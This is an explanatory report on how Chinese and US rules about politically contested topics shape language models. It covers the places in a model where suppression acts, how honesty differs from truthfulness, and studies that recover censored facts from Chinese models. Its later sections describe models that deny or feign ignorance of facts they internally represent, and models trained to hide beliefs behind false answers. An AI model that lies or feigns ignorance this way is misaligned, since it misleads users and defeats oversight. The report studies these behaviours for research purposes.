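# What mandated suppression of politically contested concepts does to a language model's knowledge and honesty

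## What the rules require and where suppression acts in a model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies train these models on huge collections of writing and offer them to the public as chatbots and writing tools. People ask them about history and politics, and some governments have responded with rules about the answers. China requires companies that run public chatbots to exclude specified political content from them. The United States has no such federal rule for the open market, but since July 2025 it has set conditions on the models that federal agencies buy.

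Both sets of rules are mandates, meaning laws, standards or procurement rules that fix how a model must treat certain subjects. These subjects are contested concepts, whose facts, meaning or legitimacy are in political dispute. The Chinese government restricts discussion of the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989, so even the basic facts are in dispute. Most of the facts about Taiwan are agreed (the island has its own government, army and currency), but people dispute whether they make it a state. People also disagree about what systemic racism means and whether it explains the statistical gaps between racial groups.

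A developer can comply in two ways. Output-level suppression leaves the stored knowledge intact but makes the model refuse, evade or give an approved reply. Representation-level removal changes the training data, the weights (the adjustable numbers inside the model) or the model's internal states so that the model no longer encodes the concept. Neither government uses these terms, so identifying which one each text calls for requires a close reading of the official wording.

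### China: the Interim Measures and the national standard

The basic text is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Seven ministries and agencies issued the Measures in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a university or company that builds a model but never offers it to the mainland public.

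Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It bars content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image, along with terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. It also requires providers to make their output more accurate and reliable, and Article 7 requires them to improve the truth and objectivity of their training data. The Measures do not specify which duty takes priority when an accurate answer would harm the nation's image.

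Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, correct the fault by means such as further training the model, and report to the authorities. Article 17 also requires services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state.

Two Chinese agencies, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, later quantified these duties in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) in force since 1 November 2025. The organisations that drafted it included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, all of which build language models. An appendix lists 31 risks, and the eight under "socialist core values" closely follow Article 4 of the Measures.

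The standard requires a provider to sample each source of training data before and after collecting from it. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider must drop the source. The provider must then filter the remaining data with keywords, automatic classifiers or human spot checks. It may use text from abroad, a category that includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, in "reasonable" combination with domestic text.

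At least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. This threshold applies to the model's text before any further processing, so a company cannot pass by adding a keyword filter to a model that would otherwise produce whatever it had learned.

The rule on refusals says a model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and must answer all others. A second appendix, marked "for reference", describes how to test this with two banks of at least 500 questions each. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in the first bank, which covers the political and discrimination risks. It should refuse no more than 5 percent of those in the second, which covers China's political system, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects.

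This second bank changes developers' incentives, because a model that refused everything about modern Chinese history would fail the test. Yet the standard names no event, person or territory as a subject for refusal, so a developer has to guess which bank an assessor would put a question about June 1989 in. If the assessor puts it among the questions to answer, a refusal counts against the model, and a plain factual answer may too, as harm to the national image. The remaining option is an official narrative, meaning an answer in the state's approved framing. The standard never mentions such answers, but the two requirements together seem to give developers a good reason to produce them.

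The tests in the appendix also allow some unclean items to remain in the training data. A human check of at least 4,000 items should find 96 percent of them clean, and an automated check of a tenth of the data should find 98 percent clean. If 2 percent of a billion documents were unclean, 20 million such documents would remain.

It is uncertain how strictly these requirements bind companies, even though they use the word "shall". A commercial catalogue entry, *GB/T 45654-2025*, classes the text as a recommended national standard. But the standard's introduction lists filing, testing and evaluation as its uses, so a company that needs to file a chatbot has reason to follow it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, considers it unclear how far companies will follow such standards while racing to release new models.

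The Chinese rules were still in effect in late 2026. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a September report from the state news agency Xinhua, cites the 2023 rules as part of the current framework. It also reports the internet regulator's statement that the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened review of "training and output content". The campaign behind that statement targeted fabricated information, vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. It is evidence of active enforcement, but we can infer little from it about whether the political rules have become stricter.

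### The United States: an order about purchasing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, and it appears in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Its opening section presents "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as an ideology that distorts what AI models produce. It counts as part of DEI the incorporation of "concepts like" these five:

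- critical race theory, a school of legal scholarship that treats racism as built into law and institutions
- "transgenderism", which the order does not define
- unconscious bias, or prejudice that people do not notice in themselves
- intersectionality, the idea that disadvantages of race, sex and class combine
- systemic racism, or racial disadvantage that institutions produce whatever the individuals in them intend

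The word "like" leaves the list open. The same sentence also includes "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex" as part of DEI, so the order as written is directed against suppression.

All five concepts appear only in this statement of purpose. The operative part directs agency heads to buy only language models built according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means a model must not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its output unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

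The order does not require a model to refuse questions about systemic racism, or to lose the concept. A model that explained critical race theory, attributed it to its proponents and reported critics' objections would appear to satisfy both principles. But the order doesn't define "dogma", and a nervous vendor could decide that the safest course is for its model to avoid the five subjects altogether. That would be a reaction to commercial pressure, since the order's wording gives no basis for it.

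The order applies only to federal procurement, and it states that the government should hesitate to regulate what models do in the private marketplace. Its sanction is contractual. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor has not complied, the vendor pays to take the model out of service.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, had to turn the principles into guidance. Its memorandum of 11 December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), names none of the five concepts and drops the words "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle. Agencies must obtain an acceptable use policy, a technical description of the model or its data, materials for users, and a channel through which users can report violations. They may ask for more, including how the developer trained the model, what standing instructions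 it runs under, what its filters block, and what the vendor changed to comply with the requirements of any government other than the US federal government. The last item would cover changes a developer made to a Chinese model to meet the Interim Measures and, read literally, changes that a US state required.

Hickok (2026), writing for the legal publication Lawfare, objected that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies weak scrutiny to existing contracts. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists it as in force until 11 December 2027.

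In October 2026 two large buyers put the policy into contract language in different ways. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, issued a clause that took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government keeps the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend use of a model at any time. The wording may change again because formal rulemaking is still to come, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

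The Pentagon stayed closer to the order. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo by John Tenaglia, the department's head of acquisition policy. Tenaglia called compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplied template contract terms to enforce the two principles. OMB's memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable.

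### How a language model stores and uses knowledge

How any of these rules affects a model depends on where in the model a developer acts. Understanding that requires a rough picture of how a model works.

A model begins as a very large set of numbers, its weights, with random values. In pretraining, a program feeds it text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. After each batch of text the program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss

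L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token that really came next and p is the probability that the model gave it. The loss is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that followed. If many documents contain sentences such as "In June 1989 troops opened fire on protesters near Tiananmen Square", the adjustments make "Square" likely after "Tiananmen", and they also make soldiers, students and martial law likely in the neighbourhood of that date. The model holds no table of facts with a row for this event. The knowledge is spread over a great many weights, and the same weights also serve for other things.

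Now suppose that a user types a question. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer reads the lists for the current token and the earlier ones and adds something to the current list:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ and the lists for earlier tokens).

Here hₗ is the hidden state at layer l, the list of numbers that represents the text at that layer. Early hidden states mostly reflect the words in the text. Later ones can carry information that the question doesn't state, such as that "Beijing" and "June 1989" together point to a massacre. The model uses the last hidden state to compute probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

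A hidden state with 4,000 numbers is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and researchers have found that many concepts and behaviours vary along a direction in that space. A simple way to look for a refusal direction is to average the hidden states for questions the model refuses and subtract the average for questions it answers. If v is this difference scaled to length one, the dot product h·v measures how far a hidden state h lies along that direction.

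A probe is a more careful version of the same idea. It is a small classifier, often just p = σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. Researchers fit w and b on hidden states h with known labels, such as those for true and false statements about 1989, and then test the probe on statements not used in the fitting. If it classifies these accurately, the hidden state contains the information in an easily readable form, but this does not show that the model uses the information when it composes an answer.

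Researchers test whether a component or direction causes a behavior through ablation, which means deleting or altering it and seeing what changes in the output. Deleting a direction v from the hidden state h gives h′ = h − (h·v)v, which sets the hidden state's position along v to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If refusals stop after the deletion, the direction was helping to cause them.

A pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on example conversations and then reward the answers that they or their graders prefer. The model also learns at this stage which requests to help with and which to decline. The step from recognising a subject to choosing how to respond to it is called routing, and it is a natural target for anyone who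 wants a model to treat one subject differently from the rest.

### One question and five places to act on it

If asked what happened in Beijing in June 1989, an unsuppressed model would answer that the army cleared pro-democracy protesters from Tiananmen Square and the surrounding streets, firing on crowds and killing at least several hundred people. A developer who wants a different answer can intervene at five points.

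*Training data.* The developer can filter out documents about the crackdown before pretraining. If the filter caught every mention, the model would never learn about the crackdown. Filters rarely catch everything, because the crackdown also comes up in biographies of exiles, histories of Western arms embargoes and articles about Hong Kong vigils. A keyword list will miss some of these.

*Weights.* A developer may try to remove knowledge from a model that already has it, by further training against that knowledge or by editing the weights. These methods differ a good deal in how much they actually remove.

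In *post-training*, the developer can train the model to refuse this question or give the official narrative. This also changes the weights, but it targets the response. The question may still produce hidden states that represent the shootings before learned routing leads to a different response.

Most chatbots run with a system prompt, text that the operator places before the user's message and that the user normally does not see. A single line telling the model not to discuss sensitive episodes of Chinese history can be enough to change its answer without altering its weights.

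An *output filter* is a separate program that can check the question before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user, and replace it with a stock message. The model may have written a full and accurate answer that the user never sees.

Changing the data or the weights aims at representation-level removal, while post-training, system prompts and filters belong to output-level suppression. Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The downloaded model includes the effects of whatever the developer did to the data, the weights or the post-training, but system prompts and filters stay on the company's servers. The same model can therefore give one answer in the company's app and another on a researcher's own machine.

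The two countries' texts bear on the five places as follows.

| Place | China (Interim Measures and national standard) | United States (executive order and OMB guidance) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Mandatory: drop sources above 5 percent, filter the rest | No requirement; agencies may ask what the developer did |
| Weights | No requirement to remove political knowledge | No requirement; agencies should avoid demanding disclosure of weights |
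| Post-training | Mandatory result (90 percent clean output, refusal of some questions); method largely open | No hidden partisan judgments; method open |
| Hidden instructions | Left to the developer | Left to the developer; disclosing them is one way to comply |
| Output filter | Mandatory detection of illegal user input, and a duty to stop illegal output | Left to the developer; agencies may ask what it blocks |

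The entry on post-training describes an optional technique, since the Chinese standard suggests fine-tuning on safety examples but does not require it. A system prompt also acts before the model produces its text, so it seems to count towards the 90 percent as well. A developer would probably not want to rely on a system prompt alone, because users often find ways around such instructions and Article 14 of the Measures already gives retraining as a remedy for illegal output.

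The rules and the research literature differ most on removing knowledge from a model's weights. Neither country's text requires this for any political subject. The Chinese standard mentions "machine unlearning" as one way to deal with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave on a particular input. A developer is free to use the same technique to remove knowledge of June 1989.

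## Knowledge, truthfulness and honesty

A chatbot that denies the shootings of June 1989 makes a false statement, whatever method its developer used to produce the denial. Whether the denial is also dishonest depends on what the model represents as true, so the same words may be dishonest if the developer suppressed the fact but not if the developer removed it.

### What the words mean

Truthfulness is agreement between what a model says and the facts. Honesty is agreement between what it says and what it represents as true, and it includes admitting what it does not know. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, put the core of both into logical form and added a third property, for beliefs. For every statement S:

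- Truthful: if the model states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the model states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the model believes S, then S is true.

A model that is honest and has no false beliefs is also truthful. But an honest model with a false belief will state a falsehood, and a dishonest one can state a truth by accident. A model that never says anything counts as both truthful and honest. Evans and colleagues therefore also describe a "broad" truthfulness, which requires a model to avoid misleading people with true statements and to be open about the limits of its knowledge. They prefer the narrow version for public standards because the broad one is too vague to enforce.

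Even the narrow version needs a fact to check answers against, such as whether troops fired on crowds in Beijing. The meaning of "systemic racism" is itself disputed, so a grader who marks an answer about it false may be taking a side. Evans and colleagues worried that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship.

Knowledge is harder to pin down. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define it as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. They pair every correct answer to a question with every plausible incorrect one, score them all, and compute

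K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

A test question might ask which Communist Party leader lost his post for opposing the 1989 crackdown. The answer is Zhao Ziyang. If a model scores his name above three of four wrong names, K is 0.75. Perfect knowledge, K = 1, would require scoring it above all four. K also depends on whether the scores are the probabilities the model gives to each answer or come from a probe of its hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues use the term "hidden knowledge" for cases where the probe yields a clearly higher K than any score based on the model's output.

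*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) divides honesty about knowledge into self-knowledge and self-expression. Self-knowledge is recognising what one knows and doesn't know, so that one can say "I don't know" when appropriate. Self-expression is stating what one knows faithfully, without changing the answer when someone rewords the question or reveals their own opinion. A model that knows the fact about June 1989 but withholds it fails at self-expression, while a model that has lost the fact and invents a fluent answer fails at self-knowledge.

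Researchers often test self-knowledge by sampling many answers to each question and counting the question as known if enough of them are right. *BeHonest* (2024) uses this to compute a self-knowledge rate, the share of questions that are either known and answered correctly or unknown and answered with "I don't know". This works badly for a suppressed model. If the model replies "I have no information" every time someone asks about June 1989, the sampling step classifies the question as unknown, and the reply then counts toward the rate as an admission of ignorance.

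### How MASK separates lying from being wrong

A model that gives a wrong date may be lying or mistaken, and an accuracy test cannot distinguish the two. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) therefore compares a model's statements with its own beliefs. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives to a factual question when nothing pressures it to deceive, provided that it answers related questions consistently. A lie is a statement that differs from this belief and is made with the intent that someone accept it as true.

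One of the benchmark's propositions is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent (it was 11.4 percent). The benchmark first gives the model a pressure prompt, a realistic task in which a false figure would serve some purpose. It then asks about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, and adds two indirect questions if the answer is a yes or no. A second language model reads the replies and records which value the model commits to in each. Comparing the statement made under pressure (S) with the belief given in the neutral answers (B) measures honesty, and comparing B with the true figure measures accuracy. If the model evades the question under pressure or has no consistent belief, the benchmark records that separately, not as a lie.

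*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure prompts, including widely documented facts, invented statistics, and cases where the model has to defend a falsehood it has already told.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on about 1,500 examples. Among the ten in their main table, the share of lies ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Human labels agreed with the automatic pipeline in 86 percent of a sample of 150 examples. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60). All of these models are now old, but the opposite signs are good evidence that honesty and accuracy are separate quantities.

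MASK would nonetheless miss much of what political suppression does. It leaves out questions whose answers people widely debate, and it counts only false assertions as lies, so a model that dodged every question about 1989 would get a perfect honesty score. Its neutral questions are a more serious problem. A model trained to give the official narrative whenever a user simply asks would also give it consistently in response to these questions, and MASK would record it as the model's belief. MASK would then classify the model as honest but misinformed, even if the model's hidden states represented the killings accurately.

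### Six answers to one question

Suppose a user asks what happened in Beijing in June 1989. In the first five cases below, the model represents the killings as having happened, and in the sixth it no longer has that knowledge.

| Answer | Example | Untruthful? | Dishonest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | "Chinese rules for chatbots do not let me discuss that." | No, if this is the real reason | No |
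| Feigned ignorance | "I have no information about that." | Yes, about the model itself | Yes |
| Change of subject | "Tiananmen Square is home to several famous monuments." | No | Disputed |
| One-sided account | "Crowds burned army vehicles and killed several soldiers." | No | Disputed |
| Denial | "The protesters went home and nobody died." | Yes | Yes |
| False answer after loss of the fact | "The protesters went home and nobody died." | Yes | Disputed |

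When a model openly refuses, the user doesn't get the facts but can see that they are being withheld. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) ranks a good answer first, followed by a refusal, a lie of omission and a lie of commission. Even so, the October 2025 version gives "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope" as an example of a bad reply to a question about Tiananmen Square. That reply breaks the rule that no topic is off limits, which concerns neutrality and is separate from the rule against lying.

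A model that feigns ignorance makes a false statement about its own knowledge. OpenAI calls a similar reply ("I'm not aware of any such applications") a lie of omission, yet recommends it when a user is trying to get the model to confirm a chemical weapon recipe. So a developer can consider the reply a lie and still think some secrets justify it. It is less clear whether the model is aware of what it denies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) note in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that models with refusal training sometimes deny abilities they plainly have, and consider it an open question whether the models know they have them.

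The change of subject and the one-sided account contain only true sentences that the model believes, so both are honest by the formula in *Truthful AI*. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) rejects that formula and argues that an act is honest insofar as it gives the other person good reason to trust the speaker to cooperate in whatever the two are doing together. Its example is St Athanasius, who was rowing on a river when he met his persecutors and they asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He answered "Not far away" and rowed on. He said nothing false, but he deliberately told them less than they needed. Deliberate irrelevance is dishonest for the same reason, though both it and saying too little are milder than lying. OpenAI's definition of lying by omission similarly covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding.

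This broader view seems to fit political suppression better, since a user who asks about the crackdown and reads about monuments may not notice that anything is missing. But the view is hard to apply, because every account leaves something out and people disagree about which omissions matter on a contested concept. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues add that the standard for honesty depends on the purpose of the conversation. A therapist who keeps personal opinions out of a session is not being dishonest, and neither, presumably, is a bank's chatbot that will only talk about bank accounts.

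The denial is the clearest lie of the six, because the model asserts the opposite of what it represents as true. In the last case the words are identical, but whether they are honest depends on what the removal left behind. If it left a stable false belief, the model is honest but deluded. If it left no belief and the model confabulates, the statement matches no belief and is dishonest under a literal reading of the formula. MASK would record "no belief" rather than a lie, while Li and colleagues would see a failure of self-knowledge. The honest reply for this model would be "I have no information about that", even though the same reply was dishonest from a model that had the fact.

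A developer who removes a fact on purpose may also bear responsibility for what the model then says. Evans and colleagues foresaw that a developer might induce a false belief so that a system could state falsehoods and still pass as honest. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues discuss a detective who wants to infiltrate a flat-earth society that uses a lie detector, so he takes a pill that makes him believe for an evening that the earth is flat. Taken alone, his assertions that evening are honest, but they are part of a dishonest plan he made beforehand. With a language model, the developer makes the plan and the model produces the words. A closer comparison may be Evans and colleagues' example of a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be false. We might well say the company has lied, even though the spokesperson has not.

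### What shows that a model knows what it does not say

All these verdicts assume that someone can find out what the model represents as true. Researchers have four main kinds of evidence about this.

If a model usually refuses but once names Zhao Ziyang, and neither the prompt nor a search tool supplied the name, the name came from its weights. A correct yes or no is much weaker evidence, since guessing is right half the time. A model that never gives the correct answer may still know it. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three small open models. For 9 percent of the questions, a probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it.

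A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not yet post-trained, and some companies publish theirs. If the base model describes the crackdown and the chatbot built from it does not, the developer probably suppressed the fact in post-training. But the base model's answer shows only that the model had the knowledge before post-training. Later training can change what a model believes as well as what it says. Smith and colleagues point to experiments in which further training on invented documents sometimes gave a model a new false belief, though it sometimes failed, especially when the belief was implausible.

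A researcher can also have the model grade its own statements, by showing it a question with a proposed answer, asking whether the answer is correct, and measuring the probability it assigns to "True". This can reveal knowledge if post-training changed how the model composes answers but not how it judges them. Similarly, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned persona, whether its earlier statement had been true, and its replies matched their labels in 84 percent of cases. But a developer can train the grading too, and Smith and colleagues observe that questioning is least reliable when a model is maintaining a lie. A grade that contradicts the official narrative is therefore fairly strong evidence of what the model believes, while one that agrees with it could reflect either belief or training.

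Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe on about 2,000 questions and tested it on 1,700 others, such as who married whom and which label released a record. The models' knowledge scores were on average 40 percent higher with the probe than with the best measure based on their output (57 percent higher for Gemma, 14 percent for Llama). Nobody had censored these subjects, so a gap between internal and expressed knowledge is normal. A gap on a political question points to suppression only if it is larger than the gap on neutral questions of similar difficulty.

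A model's use of a fact in tasks that don't ask about it is a better sign of belief than a readable hidden state. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France will also give directions to Paris when asked the way to the capital. A model that denies the Tiananmen killings but relies on them to explain why Western governments stopped selling arms to China in 1989 shows that it believes they happened.

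One of the three main objections to inferring a model's beliefs from any of this evidence is that the model may be role-playing. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. When Smith and colleagues gave it to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reply read like a thriller and described the agent's posture and gaze. This would count as dishonest under MASK, but a novelist who writes such a scene deceives nobody. Likewise, a chatbot whose system prompt casts it as a loyal spokesman for the Chinese government could be playing a part when it gives the official narrative. That would weaken the claim that the model intends to deceive, but users could still be misled because they cannot see the prompt.

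A model's beliefs may also be unstable. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise, and Smith and colleagues suspect that the prompt had really changed its belief about itself. People's actions often show which of two contradictory statements they believe, but a chatbot in a plain conversation only produces more text. If it gives the official narrative in Chinese and a factual account in English, it may have no single belief that either answer contradicts.

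The last objection is that lie detectors, which might settle the matter, are hard to test. Researchers need examples of models that say one thing and believe another, but establishing what a model believes is itself lie detection. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model trained to call the sky green, for example, may have come to believe it, or may only have learned to repeat the words.

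Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models that state their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning but deny them in their answers. One of these uses feminine word endings when it translates a user's sentence into French, then claims not to know the user's gender. On ordinary models prompted to lie, three detectors that use hidden states or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On the 13 trained models, their accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected for beliefs that show up there. The researchers conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

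Research on political suppression is easier in one respect, because the investigator already knows the relevant fact and which subject to examine. Several kinds of evidence together can make a good case that a model still represents the killings as having happened. Calling its denial a lie also requires showing that the model uses this knowledge when it answers and means the user to believe the opposite. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues would add another condition, because they think only systems that it makes sense to treat as persons can be honest or dishonest. Someone who doubts that any chatbot meets this condition can still ask whether a chatbot's answers agree with its hidden states.

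## Do censored models still know what they will not say?

Chinese chatbots refuse political questions far more often than American ones, and their answers tend to leave more out. This alone does not show whether the models know the facts, because a model that had never learned them could also refuse, dodge the question or make something up. To find out, researchers have changed the conditions under which a censored model answers, and most of the facts then appear.

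### How Chinese and American models differ

In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the subjects from events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked nearly all the models each question in 100 separate conversations. The models date from 2023 and early 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products.

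When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of them, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 3 percent. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals. The difference in accuracy was less consistent. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, meaning they failed to convey the key facts. For BaiChuan and ChatGLM the figure was about 8 percent, within the American models' range of 6 to 10 percent.

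Some of the inaccurate answers disputed the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China identified Wei as an activist. Other answers left out the main point. One account of Chinese internet policy never mentioned the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Still others were made up. One model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

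These differences could come from the training data, since decades of censorship have removed much from the Chinese internet. In that case, a model should do worse in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu found that models did, but the gap between languages within each model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The two groups also differed much less on 30 less sensitive questions. Both results suggest that the companies deliberately restricted their models, although Pan and Xu caution that an observational study cannot establish that regulation caused this.

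Their measures were not designed to show what a model knows. The phrases they counted as refusals include the Chinese for "I do not know", so the refusal rate combines withheld knowledge with real ignorance. The answer about Liu Xiaobo is just as ambiguous, because the model might have known who Liu was and given a false answer instead, or it might have confabulated because its training data barely mentioned him.

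### Recovering facts without teaching them

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues tried to separate these two possibilities in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026). They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including the Great Leap Forward, Falun Gong, Taiwan and the origins of COVID. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, answered each question five times, and the researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers. They tuned their methods on ten of these and tested them on the other 90.

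They also needed facts to check the answers against. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model that discusses these subjects freely, answered every question 20 times, and another model split its answers into single claims. The researchers dropped claims that appeared fewer than three times and had Gemini 3 Flash check the rest, which left over 1,500 reference facts. For a question about what led to Liu Xiaobo's detention in late 2008, the reference facts include that Liu helped draft Charter 08, that the charter called for democratic freedoms, and that Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 inspired it.

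Each tested model answered every question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash then marked whether each answer stated, contradicted or did not mention a given fact. A fact counted as recovered if more of the ten answers stated it than contradicted it.

The researchers compared these results with the same model's results after interventions that changed only the text around the question, altered the model's hidden states, or trained it further. On the three largest models they tried only the text changes. Most interventions helped, but one kind reduced the number of facts recovered from both Qwen3 models. The table gives the percentage of reference facts that each model stated or contradicted over ten answers, first without any intervention and then with the one that recovered the most facts.

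| Model | Stated, untreated | Stated, best intervention | Contradicted, untreated | Contradicted, best intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26.5 | 73.2 | 43.8 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8 | 85.9 | 22.2 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1 | 92.0 | 24.8 | 3.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3 | 91.7 | 30.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5 | 80.5 | 32.2 | 7.2 |

GPT-4.1 mini, the source of the reference facts, stated 97.8 percent of them under the same procedure.

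The result for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a smaller model with 8 billion weights, is particularly informative because the researchers fine-tuned it (gave it a short extra round of training) on examples of honest behaviour in conversations unrelated to the 12 subjects. An example about exam preparation cannot teach a model who drafted Charter 08. If the model names the charter afterwards, it must have learned the name earlier and kept it through the training that taught it to give other answers.

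Lucky guesses probably don't explain why the fine-tuned model states more of the reference facts. A few of the facts are easy to guess, such as that videos of a 2019 police operation in a Hong Kong metro station spread widely on social media, but a guess is unlikely to produce Charter 77. More guessing would also lead to more errors, yet the share of facts the model contradicted fell by more than half.

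The training examples are also unlikely to have carried knowledge over from a Western model, because Qwen3-32B wrote the replies in them, and examples written by Anthropic's Claude generally worked less well. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary chat examples, also made the answers more truthful, but the benefit disappeared when DeepSeek rewrote the Alpaca replies. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that almost any further training may partly undo the censorship, or that the original Alpaca replies moved the models towards non-Chinese values. Either explanation fits with the models having kept the knowledge, since ordinary chat examples would hardly supply the missing facts.

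Without honesty fine-tuning, the smaller Qwen3 model recovered 42 percentage points fewer facts than the larger one, which could reflect either heavier suppression or less knowledge. After both models received the fine-tuning, the gap was only 4 points (73.2 against 77.3 percent). Most of the smaller model's deficit therefore seems to have come from suppression.

### How far these numbers can be trusted

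The researchers chose questions that Qwen3-32B had answered badly, so the percentages do not measure how often Chinese models get political questions wrong. They also favoured questions that drew false answers over those that drew refusals. They wanted cases where a model sometimes tells the truth and sometimes doesn't, and they expected that suppressing a model's refusals would easily get it to answer questions it always refused.

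The reference facts are a second model's account of events, which a third model checked. This matters little for a date or a name, but more for a claim that is partly interpretation, such as that the lack of a transparent investigation into the metro incident deepened public suspicion. A model that disputed this claim would be counted as contradicting a fact, even though informed people might disagree about it. The researchers call their overall rating of each answer an "honesty score", but the grader rated accuracy and completeness, so the score is closer to what this report calls truthfulness.

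Casademunt and colleagues did not test any version of these models from before the censorship training. This is a larger gap in the evidence, because their results measure how much knowledge remains but not how much the training removed. Even after fine-tuning, the 8-billion-weight model failed to recover about 27 percent of the facts. It may still have been suppressing some of these, it may have lost some, and it may never have learned others.

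*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes training the base version of Qwen2.5 to reproduce the finished chatbot's hidden states on harmless text. The match carried over to other subjects but broke down on politically sensitive questions about China. It did not break down when the same procedure was used on a pair of Llama-2 models. So Qwen's post-training changed how the model processes these subjects in particular, but the result does not show whether the model lost any facts.

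Base models may not be a politically neutral starting point either. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (Sanchez, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B-Base gave a true statement a higher probability than false alternatives. The model did so for eight of nine neutrally worded facts but only one of five provocatively worded ones. The test covered just 31 facts, and the provocative items stated different facts from the neutral ones, so wording may not explain the gap.

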